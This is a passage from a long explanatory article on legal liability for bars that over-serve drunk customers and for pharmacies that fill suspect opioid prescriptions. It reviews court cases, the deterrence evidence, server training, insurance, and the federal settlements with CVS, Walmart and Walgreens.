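- The employee who made the sale actually attended one.
- The employer did not "directly or indirectly" encourage the employee to break the law.

A company can serve drinks only through people, so if the law does not treat the bartender's act as the company's, the victim usually has no claim against the company.

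### How the Texas safe harbour works

John Parker went to the opening night of Slick Willie's, a pool hall near Houston, in November 1999. By his account, the staff gave him ten to fifteen free drinks, including two from the manager, Craig Watson. He argued with another customer, and Watson asked him to leave. The other man punched him in the car park, and he fell and hit his head on the pavement. Parker sued the bar for over-serving both men, alleging that he had a fractured skull and disabling brain injuries.

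The Texas Supreme Court first interpreted the safe harbour in *20801, Inc. v. John L. Parker* (2008). Both sides agreed that the bar, Slick Willie's, had met the two training conditions, so the dispute was about encouragement of over-service. Chief Justice Jefferson held that the bar must prove the training conditions and the plaintiff must prove encouragement. A bar can easily show that it requires training and that a server attended, but there are too many ways to encourage over-service for a bar to prove that it avoided them all.

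Slick Willie's argued that an employer must encourage a violation knowingly, or at least with conscious indifference. Jefferson required only negligence, so a plaintiff can win by showing that a reasonable bar owner would have known that the owner's conduct encourages staff to over-serve. His examples were an owner who serves drunk customers himself, one who fails to punish over-service, and one who sets a very high sales quota regardless of how few customers come in.

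The bar does not have to show that it enforced its rules on the night in question, or even that it had a formal policy against over-service. Jefferson reasoned that a bar needs the safe harbour only when a trained server has broken the rules, so a bar that had to prove perfect enforcement would never benefit from it. But the safe harbour does not cover over-service by a manager who can hire and fire staff or who runs the business, because such a manager counts as the employer.

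Parker had no evidence that he was obviously drunk when Watson gave him the two drinks, or that anyone had encouraged the staff to over-serve. The court sent the case back so that he could look for such evidence, because he could not have foreseen the new standard. Evidence of encouragement would be hard to find, since it usually comes from how a bar behaves over time and this one had just opened.

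Later plaintiffs have had the same difficulty. The Texas Civil Justice League's summary, *Austin Court of Appeals Affirms Defense Summary Judgment in Dram Shop Case*, describes a suit against a bar called Shooters. Nobody disputed the training, so the plaintiffs had to prove encouragement, and they lost without a trial.

The state's alcohol commission, TABC, applies a stricter version of the safe harbour when deciding whether to punish a bar through its licence. Everyone who serves alcohol, and their immediate managers, must be certified within 30 days of being hired. The bar must have written policies that every employee has read and understood, and it loses the protection once it has three such violations in twelve months. A bar with three violations could therefore lose the safe harbour for its licence but keep it in court, although a plaintiff might use the violations as evidence that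 the owner never punished anyone. The server has no protection in either case, and TABC warns that he will probably be arrested.

### Defences based on everyday practice

Other states consider how the bar operates. In Maine, a bar can show a jury that its staff attended an approved course and that it was following responsible policies "at the time of service". Under the Maine Legislature's *Evidence of responsible serving practices*, this evidence counts in the bar's favour but does not by itself settle whether the bar was negligent.

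New Hampshire gives such evidence more weight. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Responsible Business Practices Defense*, serving a customer is not negligent if the bar was following the practices of an ordinarily prudent person. Because that is close to the definition of reasonable care, the defence's practical value lies in its list of things a jury can consider, such as whether the bar had enough trained staff for its size, offered food and promoted safe ways home. The defence fails if the server actually knew that the customer was drunk.

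Suppose a trained bartender sees that a customer can hardly stand and serves him anyway, and the customer kills someone on the drive home. In Texas, the employer is not liable unless the victim's family can prove that it encouraged such service, whatever the bartender knew. In New Hampshire, the bartender's knowledge defeats the employer's defence based on training. In Maine, the jury hears about the training and decides how much weight to give it, and jurors may well think that a trained bartender had less excuse.

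If the bartender instead failed to notice because he was serving 200 people on his own, the Texas employer is still protected from liability unless a court treats the understaffing as encouragement. The New Hampshire employer may be held liable, because the jury considers staffing among other things. The Texas rule is clearer about what an owner has to do, but it gives him less reason to hire a second bartender.

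The *Maine Liquor Liability Act* also protects licensed sellers from liability for damages caused by refusing to serve a customer, if they refuse in a good-faith effort to keep him from becoming visibly drunk. A server who is unsure whether to serve someone therefore has little legal reason to do so.

### Road deaths in states that made bars liable

The most influential evidence on whether dram shop laws save lives is a review for the Community Preventive Services Task Force, an independent American panel that assesses public health measures. *Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives* (Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues, 2011) found eleven studies, six of which estimated the change in alcohol-related road deaths. The median estimate was a fall of 6.4 per cent, and the estimates ranged from 3.7 to 11.3 per cent. In a state with 300 such deaths a year,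 the median fall would mean about 19 fewer.

Ten of the eleven were panel studies, which follow many states over several years and compare death rates with and without bar liability, allowing for influences such as the drinking age. When a study had rates from before and after a change, the reviewers calculated its effect as

effect = [(I after ÷ C after) ÷ (I before ÷ C before) − 1] × 100%,

where I is the rate in the places that introduced liability and C is the rate in the comparison places. If the rate fell from 100 to 80 in the first group and from 100 to 85 in the second, the effect would be a fall of about 6 per cent, not 20, because most of the improvement happened everywhere.

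This comparison removes national trends, but not the effects of other changes in the same state at the same time. Holder, Wagenaar and colleagues (1990) ran into this problem in North Carolina while preparing *Alcoholic Beverage Server Liability and the Reduction of Alcohol-Related Problems*, a report for the federal road safety agency. Courts there opened bars to lawsuits in 1982 and 1983, and a major drunk-driving law took effect in October 1983. Crashes seemed to fall, but the researchers gave up on a statistical test because they could not separate the effects of the two changes.

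The six estimates are also not fully independent, because the studies cover many of the same states and years, mostly in the 1980s and early 1990s. The study by Stout and colleagues may not belong with the others, since the review's evidence table, the Community Guide's *Preventing Excessive Alcohol Consumption*, describes it as a survey of self-reported drinking and driving, not a count of deaths. Leaving it out does not weaken the result, because the median of the other five estimates is about 7.5 per cent.

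A bigger problem is that the evidence is old. The Task Force's summary, the Community Guide's *Alcohol Excessive Consumption*, still relies on a search that ended in October 2007, and most of the studies predate the caps, short deadlines and stricter proof rules that many states have since adopted. The Task Force lists the effect of such limits as an open question. Lawyers expected them to matter. Holder and colleagues asked seven experts to score features of state law from +10 to −10 by how much they exposed bars to liability. The experts gave strict liability 9.7 and a cap below $100,000 −8.6, so a low cap nearly cancelled out strict liability. Illinois, which has both, ranked in the lower half.

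The review is therefore evidence that the dram shop laws of the 1980s and early 1990s had a modest effect. It is much weaker evidence about a law like the current Texas one, which has a demanding standard of proof and a safe harbour.

### Texas crashes after two lawsuits

Wagenaar and Holder (1991), in *Effects of Alcoholic Beverage Server Liability on Traffic Crash Injuries*, studied Texas crash data from 1978 to 1988, when the state's bars went from almost no risk of liability to a substantial one. They counted single-vehicle crashes at night that injured someone, because many of these involve alcohol. These crashes fell by 6.5 per cent after victims' families filed a major suit against a bar in January 1983, and by another 5.3 per cent after a second suit in November 1984, for a combined fall of about 11.5 per cent.

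The researchers allowed for national crash trends, a Texas drunk-driving law, a seat-belt law and a higher drinking age, but their estimates are still imprecise. Rammohan and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.5 to 11.3 per cent for the first fall and 0.4 to 10.1 per cent for the second, so either effect could have been close to zero. Adjusting for national trends also can't account for changes peculiar to Texas, such as those in its oil industry.

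The falls came when the families filed their suits, more than two years before the Texas Supreme Court recognised that bars could be liable. Holder and colleagues, who reported the same analysis in 1990, attributed this timing to publicity. They found no coverage of the subject in Texas newspapers before 1983, but the trade press then began running large headlines about the suits. On this account, bar owners changed their behaviour because they feared a liability that no Texas court had yet imposed.

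If publicity caused the fall, the effect might have faded as news coverage declined. Holder and colleagues tested this and found that a sudden, permanent fall fitted the data better than a temporary one. The Community Guide's evidence table contradicts their report, describing a sudden but temporary effect followed by a gradual, permanent one.

### Actors who pretend to be drunk

If liability works by making servers refuse drunk customers, refusals should be common. In a test reported by Medical Xpress (2024), researchers sent actors to 300 bars and restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area to order a drink while slurring their words, fumbling and seeming confused. Only 21 per cent refused to serve them. Robert Saltz, a researcher who had also worked on the 1990 federal report, was disheartened that bans on serving drunk customers had achieved so little.

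Servers in Minnesota did even worse. Newswise's *Restaurants and bars overserve alcohol despite policy designed to deter them* describes a test at 396 establishments, only seven of which refused service. About half were in places where police record where drunk drivers had their last drink, so that officials can identify problem bars. The actors got a drink in 99 per cent of establishments in those places and 97 per cent of the others. The result of a test in one British city was closer to the Californian one. The Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Law preventing illegal sales of alcohol to drunken customers 'routinely broken'* (2014) reports that 84 per cent of attempts to buy alcohol at 73 premises succeeded.

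In two tests using actors, servers in California refused service more often than servers in Minnesota, even though California bars are largely immune from suits over drunk adults and Minnesota has a dram shop statute. This doesn't support the idea that the threat of a lawsuit makes refusal routine. It also doesn't show that liability makes servers careless, because the two tests used different actors and methods.

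These tests differ slightly from ordinary over-service because the server sees a stranger who arrives drunk and orders one drink, rather than a customer she has already served several times. She may know less about the stranger, but she also has less to lose by refusing him, since he has no tab and no friends at the bar. The actors also showed the signs of drunkenness that courts expect a server to recognise.

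Holder and colleagues found more encouraging results by asking bars directly. In a trade magazine's survey, half of the respondents in four high-liability states said they refused drunk customers more than once or twice a month, compared with 34 per cent in five low-liability states. But only 11.7 per cent of the 7,200 licence holders replied, and owners worried about lawsuits have an obvious reason to say their staff refuse drunk customers.

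### Server training

In the same survey, bars in high-liability and low-liability states trained their staff about equally often, which gives little reason to think that liability alone leads bars to train. Texas encourages training through the safe harbour, and Oregon requires it. From December 1986, every Oregon server had to take a course every five years. Holder and Wagenaar report a statistically significant fall in single-vehicle night crashes in *Mandated Server Training and Alcohol-Involved Traffic Crashes*, although only a little over half of servers and managers had taken the course by December 1989.

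The best evidence for training as a policy comes from only one state, Oregon. The training requirement there reached almost every bar, including those whose owners would never have volunteered. Texas law, by contrast, does not require training, as the Texas Alcoholic Beverage Commission (TABC) confirms, so an owner who does not fear a lawsuit can skip it.

Training may also work better when it reaches owners and managers, who set the rules. *Project ARM*, by Toomey, Wagenaar and colleagues, tested one-to-one advice for them on how to prevent illegal sales and communicate with staff. The researchers sent actors and underage-looking buyers to five bars that received the advice and nine that did not. The trial was too small to settle the matter, and the researchers did not assign the bars at random. But the idea fits Jefferson's examples of encouragement, since a course is unlikely to change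 a bartender's behavior if his manager sets a sales quota he can meet only by serving drunk customers.

Other programmes have combined training with undercover checks, and Rammohan and colleagues found two they could assess. In Washtenaw County, Michigan, service to actors fell by 14.8 per cent relative to a comparison area, and the share of arrested drunk drivers who had come from the targeted bars also fell. In Washington State, arrests linked to the targeted bars fell by 31.2 per cent, but sales to actors rose by 82.6 per cent relative to the comparison bars. The reviewers concluded that they could not tell whether such programmes work. Neither trial could show how much training would have achieved without the police.

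### Insurance

Bar owners rarely pay large judgments themselves, so they usually feel the threat of liability through their insurance premiums. How well that works depends on how insurers set those premiums.

In an invented example, serving one more drink to an obviously drunk customer earns the bar $8 and carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of a $1 million judgment. The expected cost is $50, so an owner who paid his own claims would tell his staff to refuse. If an insurer pays the claims and charges every bar in town the same premium, serving the drink costs the owner nothing. He then has a financial reason to refuse only if the insurer can tell that his bar is careless and will charge him more for it.

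Holder and colleagues found that insurers in the late 1980s mostly could not match premiums to each bar's risk. Many bars bought cover from specialist companies that often did not need a licence in the state and so did not report to its insurance commissioner. These companies had little data on claims, so they based premiums on guesses about the risk. Some states had pools for bars that could not get cover elsewhere, and careful bars in these pools subsidised dangerous ones. A few insurers had begun to offer discounts for server training, but they asked only for proof of attendance and did not look at how the bar operated. Premiums rose sharply even in California, where bars faced relatively little liability.

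Rammohan and colleagues suggested that insurance might weaken deterrence but found no study that had tested this. Maine's insurance superintendent must record the premiums and claims for liquor liability, which such a study would need.

South Carolina shows what can happen when bars must carry insurance they struggle to afford. The experts in the 1990 report scored the state third in the country for exposure to liability. In 2017 it began requiring businesses that serve alcohol after 5 p.m. to carry at least $1 million of liquor liability insurance. Premiums rose steeply, and some owners who closed their bars blamed the increase. Under such a requirement, an insurer that declines to cover a bar, or charges more than the bar can pay, in effect takes away the bar's licence. The insurer may do so because claims are high across the state, so even a careful owner may have to close.

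Owners particularly objected to joint and several liability, under which an injured person can collect the whole judgment from any one of the defendants. Suppose a jury awards $1 million and finds the driver 80 per cent at fault and the bar 20 per cent. If the driver has no money, the bar must pay the full $1 million. Under the Maine Liquor Liability Act, the bar would owe no more than its $200,000 share, and the injured person would bear the other $800,000. One of the Act's stated purposes is to make insurance easier to get.

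A 2025 South Carolina reform limits how much of the driver's share of the damages a bar can be made to pay. It also lets bars carry less insurance if they take certain precautions, such as ending alcohol service by midnight. This ties a bar's costs to its conduct more directly than a flat premium does. An inspector can check when a bar stops serving far more easily than whether a bartender noticed a customer's slurred speech.

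### Deterrence without refusal

The crash studies and the actor studies are hard to reconcile. According to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, about half of intoxicated drivers had their last drink at a licensed bar or restaurant. If liability cut alcohol-related road deaths by 6.4 per cent, and did so only by changing what bars do, deaths linked to bars must have fallen by about 13 per cent. Refusals seem unlikely to explain a fall that large, since servers refuse between 2 and 21 per cent of obviously drunk strangers.

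Bars may instead have made customers less likely to get drunk in the first place. In the trade magazine's survey, 9 per cent of bars in high-liability states used low-price promotions such as happy hours, compared with 30 per cent in low-liability states. The difference remained significant when the researchers left out Massachusetts, which bans happy hours. If this were the main explanation, people in states with bar liability should binge drink less, but the two studies in the Task Force review that measured binge drinking found only small falls that could have been due to chance.

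Alternatively, customers may have drunk as much as before, but fewer of them drove. Stout and colleagues found that people in states with dram shop laws had about 4 per cent lower odds of drunk driving, with no clear difference in heavy drinking. This is consistent with bars responding to liability by calling taxis, though the survey did not observe what bar staff did. Stout and colleagues also found more heavy drinking and more drunk driving where the law let adult drinkers sue the bar for their own injuries.

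The crash studies may also overstate the effect, because states that made bars liable were turning against drunk driving in other ways too. The Texas study is less open to this objection, since it found drops at two particular dates, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a very small effect.

A server has little personal reason to refuse a drunk customer. Refusing is certain to anger him and lose her the tip immediately. The chance that any one drink leads to a lawsuit is tiny, the case would come to trial years later, and her employer's insurer would probably pay. An owner can respond more easily to the threat of an unlikely and distant lawsuit, because he decides once whether to run a happy hour or pay for taxis, and his staff don't have to confront a drunk customer each time.

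## Pharmacists, pharmacy chains and suspect prescriptions

A pharmacist has more information about a customer than a bartender does. A customer who wants an opioid painkiller must give her a prescription naming the drug, the dose and the doctor, and in most states she can look up what other pharmacies have recently dispensed to him. She also has less incentive to make a sale, since she earns no tips and can lose her licence. American law expects more of her as a result. She must sometimes refuse to fill a licensed doctor's prescription, even though the doctor has examined the patient and she has not.

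### The corresponding responsibility

The federal rule is section 1306.04(a) of the regulations under the Controlled Substances Act, which governs drugs people are likely to abuse (eCFR, *Purpose of issue of prescription*). A prescription for one of these drugs is effective only if a practitioner issued it "for a legitimate medical purpose" in the usual course of practice. The practitioner is responsible for proper prescribing and dispensing, but "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription".

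An order that fails this test is not legally a prescription. The last sentence of the rule, which a pharmacy-law text from Skyscape reproduces, makes "the person knowingly filling such a purported prescription" subject to penalties along with the person who wrote it. The pharmacist does not have to repeat the doctor's diagnosis, but she can't rely on the signature alone. Pharmacy Times' *Be Aware of Corresponding Responsibility* (2019) describes a system with at least two gatekeepers.

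Federal prosecutors can charge a pharmacist with a crime, and the Justice Department can seek a civil penalty for each invalid prescription. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can also revoke a pharmacy's registration, without which it cannot sell controlled drugs. An injured person cannot sue for damages under the rule, so a dead patient's family must rely on state negligence law.

The rule applies to pharmacists who act "knowingly", whereas the tavern rule in *Rappaport* also covered a seller who merely should have known. The difference is smaller in practice, because a pharmacist who sees an obvious warning sign and decides not to ask about it may still count as knowing, through wilful blindness. The DEA has gone further when deciding whether a pharmacy should keep its registration. In 2012 it revoked the registrations of two CVS pharmacies in Sanford, Florida, on the theory that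 a pharmacist breaks the rule if she fills a prescription without resolving a red flag that she recognised or should have recognised. DEA's *United States Reaches $22 Million Settlement Agreement With CVS For Unlawful Distribution* (2015) reports that CVS later paid $22 million over two stores in the same town.

CVS has complained about this drift, objecting that the government was holding pharmacists to "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards of practice" (Richer, 2026, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*). The complaint has some force, since the regulation does not mention red flags.

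### Working through a red flag

In an invented example, a 34-year-old man brings prescriptions for oxycodone, alprazolam and carisoprodol to a pharmacy. The address on his driving licence is 180 miles away, and the doctor's office is in a third town. He has used insurance at the chain before, but today he wants to pay $600 in cash.

The pharmacist first has to notice the warning signs. Oxycodone is an opioid, alprazolam is a sedative and carisoprodol is a muscle relaxant. Pharmacists call the combination a "trinity", and people who abuse opioids seek it out because the other two drugs strengthen the high. Opioids and sedatives both slow breathing, so doses that a patient could survive separately may kill him when taken together. The distance he travelled is suspicious because he must have passed dozens of pharmacies on the way, and so is the fact that he paid cash, since an insurer might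 have rejected the claim if he had already filled the same prescription elsewhere.

None of this proves anything, so she asks him why he came so far. She checks the state's prescription drug monitoring programme, a database of the controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed to each patient. Then she calls the doctor and asks what the diagnosis is and why the patient needs all three drugs at once.

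Suppose the doctor says the man had spinal surgery two weeks ago and is staying with his sister near the pharmacy. He lost his insurance when he lost his job. The database shows no other supplier, and the doctor agrees to cancel the alprazolam. The pharmacist has resolved the red flags, so she writes down what she learned and fills the two remaining prescriptions.

Suppose instead that a receptionist confirms that the doctor wrote the prescriptions but cannot give a diagnosis, and the database shows that the man got the same three drugs from another doctor nine days ago. Now the pharmacist should refuse. The receptionist has confirmed only that the prescriptions came from the doctor, which the pharmacist never doubted. She worries that the doctor runs a pill mill, a practice that sells prescriptions to anyone who pays, and such a doctor would vouch for his own prescriptions. In *United States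 v. Hayes* (1979), a federal appeals court held that a doctor's verification is some evidence of a pharmacist's innocence but "not an insurance policy".

A written record protects the pharmacist if an investigator later asks about the sale. The Justice Department's *Consolidated Complaint in Intervention* (2024) describes a form that CVS tried out for this purpose in 2018. Pharmacists had to note the dose, the diagnosis, and every red flag and how they had resolved it. They also had to note whether they had checked the database, called the doctor and filled the prescription.

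The whole procedure could easily take fifteen minutes. The department quotes a CVS pharmacist who described having less than a minute to judge whether a prescription was accurate and safe.

### What makes a careless prescriber a criminal

In 2022, the Supreme Court considered what mental state the most serious charge requires. Juries had convicted two doctors, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, of unlawfully dispensing drugs through their prescriptions. Section 841 of title 21 makes it a crime, "except as authorized", for any person to "knowingly or intentionally" dispense a controlled substance. Both men knew they were prescribing opioids, but they disputed whether the government also had to prove they knew the prescriptions were unauthorised.

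In *Ruan v. United States*, Breyer (2022) held for the Court that the statute's mental state requirement also applies to the words "except as authorized" (Justia, *Ruan v. United States*, 2022). Once a defendant produces some evidence that he had authority to act as he did, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he knowingly or intentionally acted without authority.

The government had proposed testing whether the doctor had made an objectively reasonable effort to practise medicine properly. Breyer rejected this test because it would make a defendant's guilt depend on what an imaginary reasonable doctor would have thought. A doctor who sincerely believes in a reckless way of treating pain therefore does not commit this crime. Jurors do not have to believe he is sincere, though, and they are less likely to believe it the further his practice is from ordinary medicine.

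The Court's reasoning should also apply to a pharmacist facing the same charge, although the case did not involve one, because section 841 applies to "any person" and pharmacists rely on the same exception for authorised conduct. The ruling changes less for pharmacists than for doctors, because the regulation already made pharmacists liable only if they knowingly filled an invalid prescription.

*Ruan* interpreted a criminal statute, so it does not set the standard for negligence suits or decisions about a pharmacy's registration. A pharmacist who misses a blatant red flag because she is rushing has probably not committed a crime, but her employer may still have to defend its registration, and in some states the customer can sue.

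### Customers and strangers in the civil courts

Indiana's highest court recognised a customer's claim in *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994). The customer had become addicted to propoxyphene, a painkiller, and a Hook's pharmacy kept refilling his prescriptions much faster than the prescribed dose required. The chain argued that it had no duty to second-guess his doctors.

Justice Sullivan held that when a customer refills a prescription unreasonably fast, the pharmacist must stop until the doctor gives explicit instructions to continue. He considered the relationship between the parties, the foreseeability of the harm and public policy. A pharmacist has a direct relationship with her customer, is trained to know what the drug does, and has the refill dates in her records. The chain feared that the duty would create conflict between pharmacists and doctors, but Sullivan thought a phone call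 to the doctor was more likely to help the patient than to damage his treatment. An Indiana statute already protected pharmacists from liability for refusing in good faith to fill a prescription that would feed an addiction, so a pharmacist could safely comply with the new duty.

The ruling let the case go to a jury, which could still decide that the customer was mostly to blame. Hook-SupeRx is now a CVS subsidiary, and the Justice Department named it as a defendant in 2024.

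An addict who sues a pharmacy has often lied to doctors or broken the law to get his pills, and some courts bar claims that arise from the plaintiff's own wrongdoing. West Virginia's highest court declined to apply that bar in 2015, in *Tug Valley Pharmacy v. All Plaintiffs Below*. Former patients of a pain clinic had sued the doctors and pharmacies that supplied them, and many admitted to drug crimes. The court left juries to compare the patients' fault with the defendants'.

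Third parties injured by a pharmacy's customers have fared worse in court. In June 2004, Gregory Sanchez and Robert Martinez had stopped beside a Las Vegas highway to deal with a flat tyre when Patricia Copening, who was under the influence of prescription drugs, drove into them. She killed Sanchez and seriously injured Martinez. A year earlier, a state task force had written to pharmacies that supplied her, telling them that she had obtained about 4,500 hydrocodone pills from thirteen pharmacies in twelve months.

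The Nevada Supreme Court dismissed the claims against the pharmacies in *Sanchez v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009). Like Maryland's court in *Warr*, the majority required a special relationship, and it found none between a pharmacy and an unidentified member of the public. It drew on the court's earlier decisions refusing to make bars liable for drunk customers. It also did not find that Nevada's pharmacy laws existed to protect other road users. Two dissenting justices thought the task force's letter should have been enough to create a duty.

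Two years later, in *Klasch v. Walgreen*, the same court held that a pharmacist who knows of a risk specific to a customer, such as an allergy, must warn the customer or call the doctor. So a Nevada pharmacy owes a duty to the customer who takes the pills, but not to someone that customer injures while driving.

Bar liability usually works the other way round. In Illinois, the injured stranger can sue the bar but the drinker cannot. One reason for the difference is that a pharmacist is a health professional with a patient, while few people would say that a bartender looks after the drinker's health. Another is that a bartender can see that a customer is drunk just before he drives, while a pharmacist hands over a month's supply without knowing when the customer will take it or whether she will then drive. The majority's reliance on its dram shop cases is less persuasive. Most states let victims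 sue bars in at least some circumstances, so the same comparison would lead many other courts towards liability.

A careful pharmacist might also have seen nothing wrong in her own store's records. Going by the figures in the task force's letter, Copening was getting about twelve pills a day, which no pharmacist should have thought normal. But if she had divided her purchases evenly among the thirteen pharmacies, each would have supplied only about one pill a day, and the danger would have been apparent only from their combined records.

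### Orders that a computer has stopped

Drug distributors, the wholesalers that supply pharmacies, routinely see that kind of total. DEA regulations require them to run a system that detects suspicious orders and to report those orders to the agency. An order is suspicious if it is unusually large, unusually frequent or out of line with the customer's normal pattern. The DEA also requires a distributor either to refuse a suspicious order or to investigate it first and ship only if the drugs are unlikely to end up on the illegal market.

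A distributor has to act on less knowledge than a pharmacist does. Suspicion is enough, even if the distributor doesn't know that anything illegal has happened. The distributor also has to tell the government, whereas the federal rule on prescriptions does not require a pharmacist to report a customer she turns away.

The distributor in *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017) had settled an earlier DEA case in 2009 and installed a program that held any order that was unusual for the pharmacy placing it. Staff were supposed to investigate, but they often released the order without a convincing explanation or reduced it to a size that the program would accept. They reported almost none of the held orders, and the DEA revoked the company's registration.

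Masters argued that a hold by its computer program was only a prompt for a second look and did not make an order suspicious. Judge Pillard, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the revocation. The program's criteria closely matched those in the regulation, so an order it held was suspicious until Masters investigated and found a good reason for the order.

The decision depended on a regulation that defined a suspicious order in terms a computer could apply, and on the business's existing duty to report such orders. It does not mean that every automated alert counts as knowledge. Plaintiffs now suing AI companies over automated flags on users' conversations have no equivalent federal regulation to rely on.

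### What a chain knows and what its pharmacist knows

A pharmacy chain has both kinds of information. Its pharmacists meet the customers, and its headquarters can see every prescription its branches fill. CVS, the largest American chain, has more than 9,000 pharmacies and fills over a billion prescriptions a year. The Justice Department sued CVS in 2024, alleging that the company used this information badly and kept much of it from its pharmacists. CVS strongly disputed the allegations, and no court decided whether they were true.

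According to the department, CVS's software did not alert pharmacists to most of the red flags in the company's own training materials, although the company had the data to do so. It also did not notify one branch when another had refused a customer. A pharmacist in Indiana described a man who twice collected his mother's morphine, went straight to the store's toilet and left pink residue behind, apparently from crushing the tablets. The pharmacist stopped filling the prescriptions and called the doctor, but the patient started using another CVS.

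CVS headquarters also collected data on how doctors prescribed. The department alleged that CVS did not share the data with pharmacists, and that it deliberately gave them no place in the software to leave notes about a doctor. CVS feared that pharmacists would use such notes "to justify automatically refusing a prescription". It also told branches not to keep their own lists of blocked doctors. When it took over the pharmacies in Target stores, it dropped the blocks Target had put in place.

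Howard Diamond, who ran pain clinics in Texas, was one of the doctors Target had blocked. In 2016 he prescribed the second-most hydrocodone doses in the state. A report to CVS headquarters in December 2014 described staff at one branch who had stopped filling his prescriptions because he would not verify them. A couple of hours later they were told to start again. Between 2014 and July 2017, staff referred Diamond to the compliance group at headquarters thirteen times.

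CVS had a respectable reason for resisting blanket blocks. A doctor who writes some corrupt prescriptions may also have patients with cancer, and pharmacists are responsible for each prescription separately. But that reason supports giving pharmacists more information about the doctor, rather than withholding it, so that they know which prescriptions to examine closely.

The allegations about cost are harder for CVS to answer. The department alleged that CVS dropped the 2018 checklist after estimating that it would add $11 million in labour costs. If each death counts as a $5 million loss, as in the earlier examples, Learned Hand's formula would have required the checklist if it prevented three deaths. The full burden was higher, because every extra question delays patients with genuine prescriptions. Still, three deaths is very few compared with the more than twelve billion opioid doses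 CVS sold between 2015 and 2020.

In 2019 CVS added a stronger alert, which required pharmacists to call the doctor before filling prescriptions for a trinity or an extremely high dose. The alerts overwhelmed the stores. CVS paused the system and brought it back in November with the call optional, and an internal analysis then found that pharmacists skipped the call more than 80 per cent of the time. The department concluded from the number of alerts that CVS was receiving an enormous number of dangerous prescriptions, though the threshold for an alert might instead have been too low.

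Other limits were set at levels that are hard to defend. CVS reviewed the profiles of patients who received unusual amounts of opioids, but in April 2018 it had enough staff to examine only those whose prescriptions came to at least 3,000 morphine milligram equivalents a day. This unit puts different opioids on one scale, and 3,000 equivalents is about 67 of the strongest common oxycodone tablets. Federal guidelines at the time urged doctors to avoid going above 90 equivalents a day.

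### Adding up a company's knowledge

These facts raise a legal problem because the regulation penalises a person who *knowingly* fills an invalid prescription. Suppose a chain's pharmacist in Dallas learns that a doctor sells prescriptions, and its pharmacist in Houston, who has never heard of the doctor, fills one. Whether the chain broke the rule depends on whether a court will combine the Dallas pharmacist's knowledge with the Houston pharmacist's act.

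Some courts will combine what different employees know when deciding what a company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told jurors that the bank knew whatever its employees knew in total, and the appeals court approved, reasoning that a company should not escape liability by dividing its work into compartments. In 2010, another federal appeals court refused to apply this idea to the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly submit false bills to the government. It worried that a company could be liable for fraud even though nobody in it had a guilty mind.

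The government largely avoided the issue in the pharmacy cases by alleging that individual employees knew. It alleged that many pharmacists recognised invalid prescriptions and filled them anyway, and that compliance staff at CVS headquarters had identified particular doctors as pill mills but let the stores keep filling their prescriptions. If that is true, someone with the power to stop the sales knew about them, and there is no need to combine what different employees knew.

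The case against Walmart rested on a similar claim. DEA's *Walmart Agrees to Pay $50 Million for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions* (2026) describes thousands of "refusal-to-fill" forms in which Walmart's pharmacists reported bad prescribers to the company's compliance team. Walmart allegedly kept filling those doctors' prescriptions. A director on the compliance team wrote in an email that driving sales was a far better use of managers' time than analysing the forms.

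Walmart's forms became evidence against it. CVS ran a trial in 2015 and 2016 in which pharmacists recorded their refusals, but then cancelled it. If a company never gathers its employees' warnings, prosecutors have less evidence to find, just as a Texas bar is less likely to be liable if its bartender paid no attention. The rule on wilful blindness does not cover a company that was merely careless about its records. A duty to keep and examine those records would address the problem more directly.

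### A county verdict and three federal settlements

Local governments tried a different claim, public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. Lake and Trumbull Counties in Ohio sued CVS, Walgreens and Walmart on this basis. They didn't have to connect a particular prescription to a particular death. Instead, they argued that the chains had let so many pills into the area that addiction had become a condition of the whole community, like polluted water. A federal jury agreed in November 2021. In August 2022 Judge Polster ordered the chains to pay $650.6 million over fifteen years towards treatment and other measures, with $306.2 million for Lake County and $344.4 million for Trumbull.

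The chains appealed, and the federal appeals court asked the Ohio Supreme Court whether state law allowed such a claim. In December 2024 the Ohio court answered that it did not, because legislators had abolished public nuisance claims based on the sale of a product when they amended the state's product liability statute. The counties had argued that the statute covered only suits for compensation and that they were instead seeking money to clean up the problem, but the court read the statute as covering both. The federal appeals court then reversed the award.

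The Ohio ruling did not address whether the chains had behaved properly, so the jury's view of the evidence was never overturned on its merits. The ruling also does not apply in states with different statutes. Other plaintiffs have lost for other reasons. Filter's *CVS, Walgreens and Walmart Beat Rx Opioid Racketeering Lawsuit* describes a Florida case in which the jury could not agree and the judge then ruled for the chains.

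By the time the $650.6 million award was overturned, the chains had agreed to settlements worth far more. HealthLeaders reports that CVS agreed in 2022 to pay state, local and tribal governments close to $5 billion over ten years. Richer puts total settlements by drugmakers, wholesalers, pharmacies and other companies at over $50 billion. As with the Texas bars of the 1980s, the threat of liability led companies to act before the courts had decided whether the liability existed.

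The federal government's own cases also ended in settlements:

| Company | Date | Payment | Some of what the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walgreens | April 2025 | $300 million, plus $50 million if it is sold, merged or transferred before fiscal year 2032 | Block prescriptions from doctors it learns are writing illegitimate ones; check that staffing is sufficient |
| Walmart | August 2026 | $50 million | Run a hotline for reports; monitor its pharmacies' dispensing; evaluate suspected doctors |
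| CVS | October 2026 | $315 million | Monitor and take reports of potentially illegal dispensing; evaluate suspected doctors |

The Justice Department's *Walgreens Agrees to Pay Up to $350 Million* sets out allegations much like those against CVS. It alleges that Walgreens refused to share its data on doctors with its pharmacists and stopped them from warning one another. The company must keep up the new measures for seven years. The department based the payment on what Walgreens could afford, so the sum is a poor guide to how serious the government thought the conduct was. The Associated Press's *Walgreens to pay up to $350 million in U.S. opioid settlement* (2025) notes that the company's already announced buyout by the investment firm Sycamore Partners would add $50 million to the payment, bringing it to the full $350 million.

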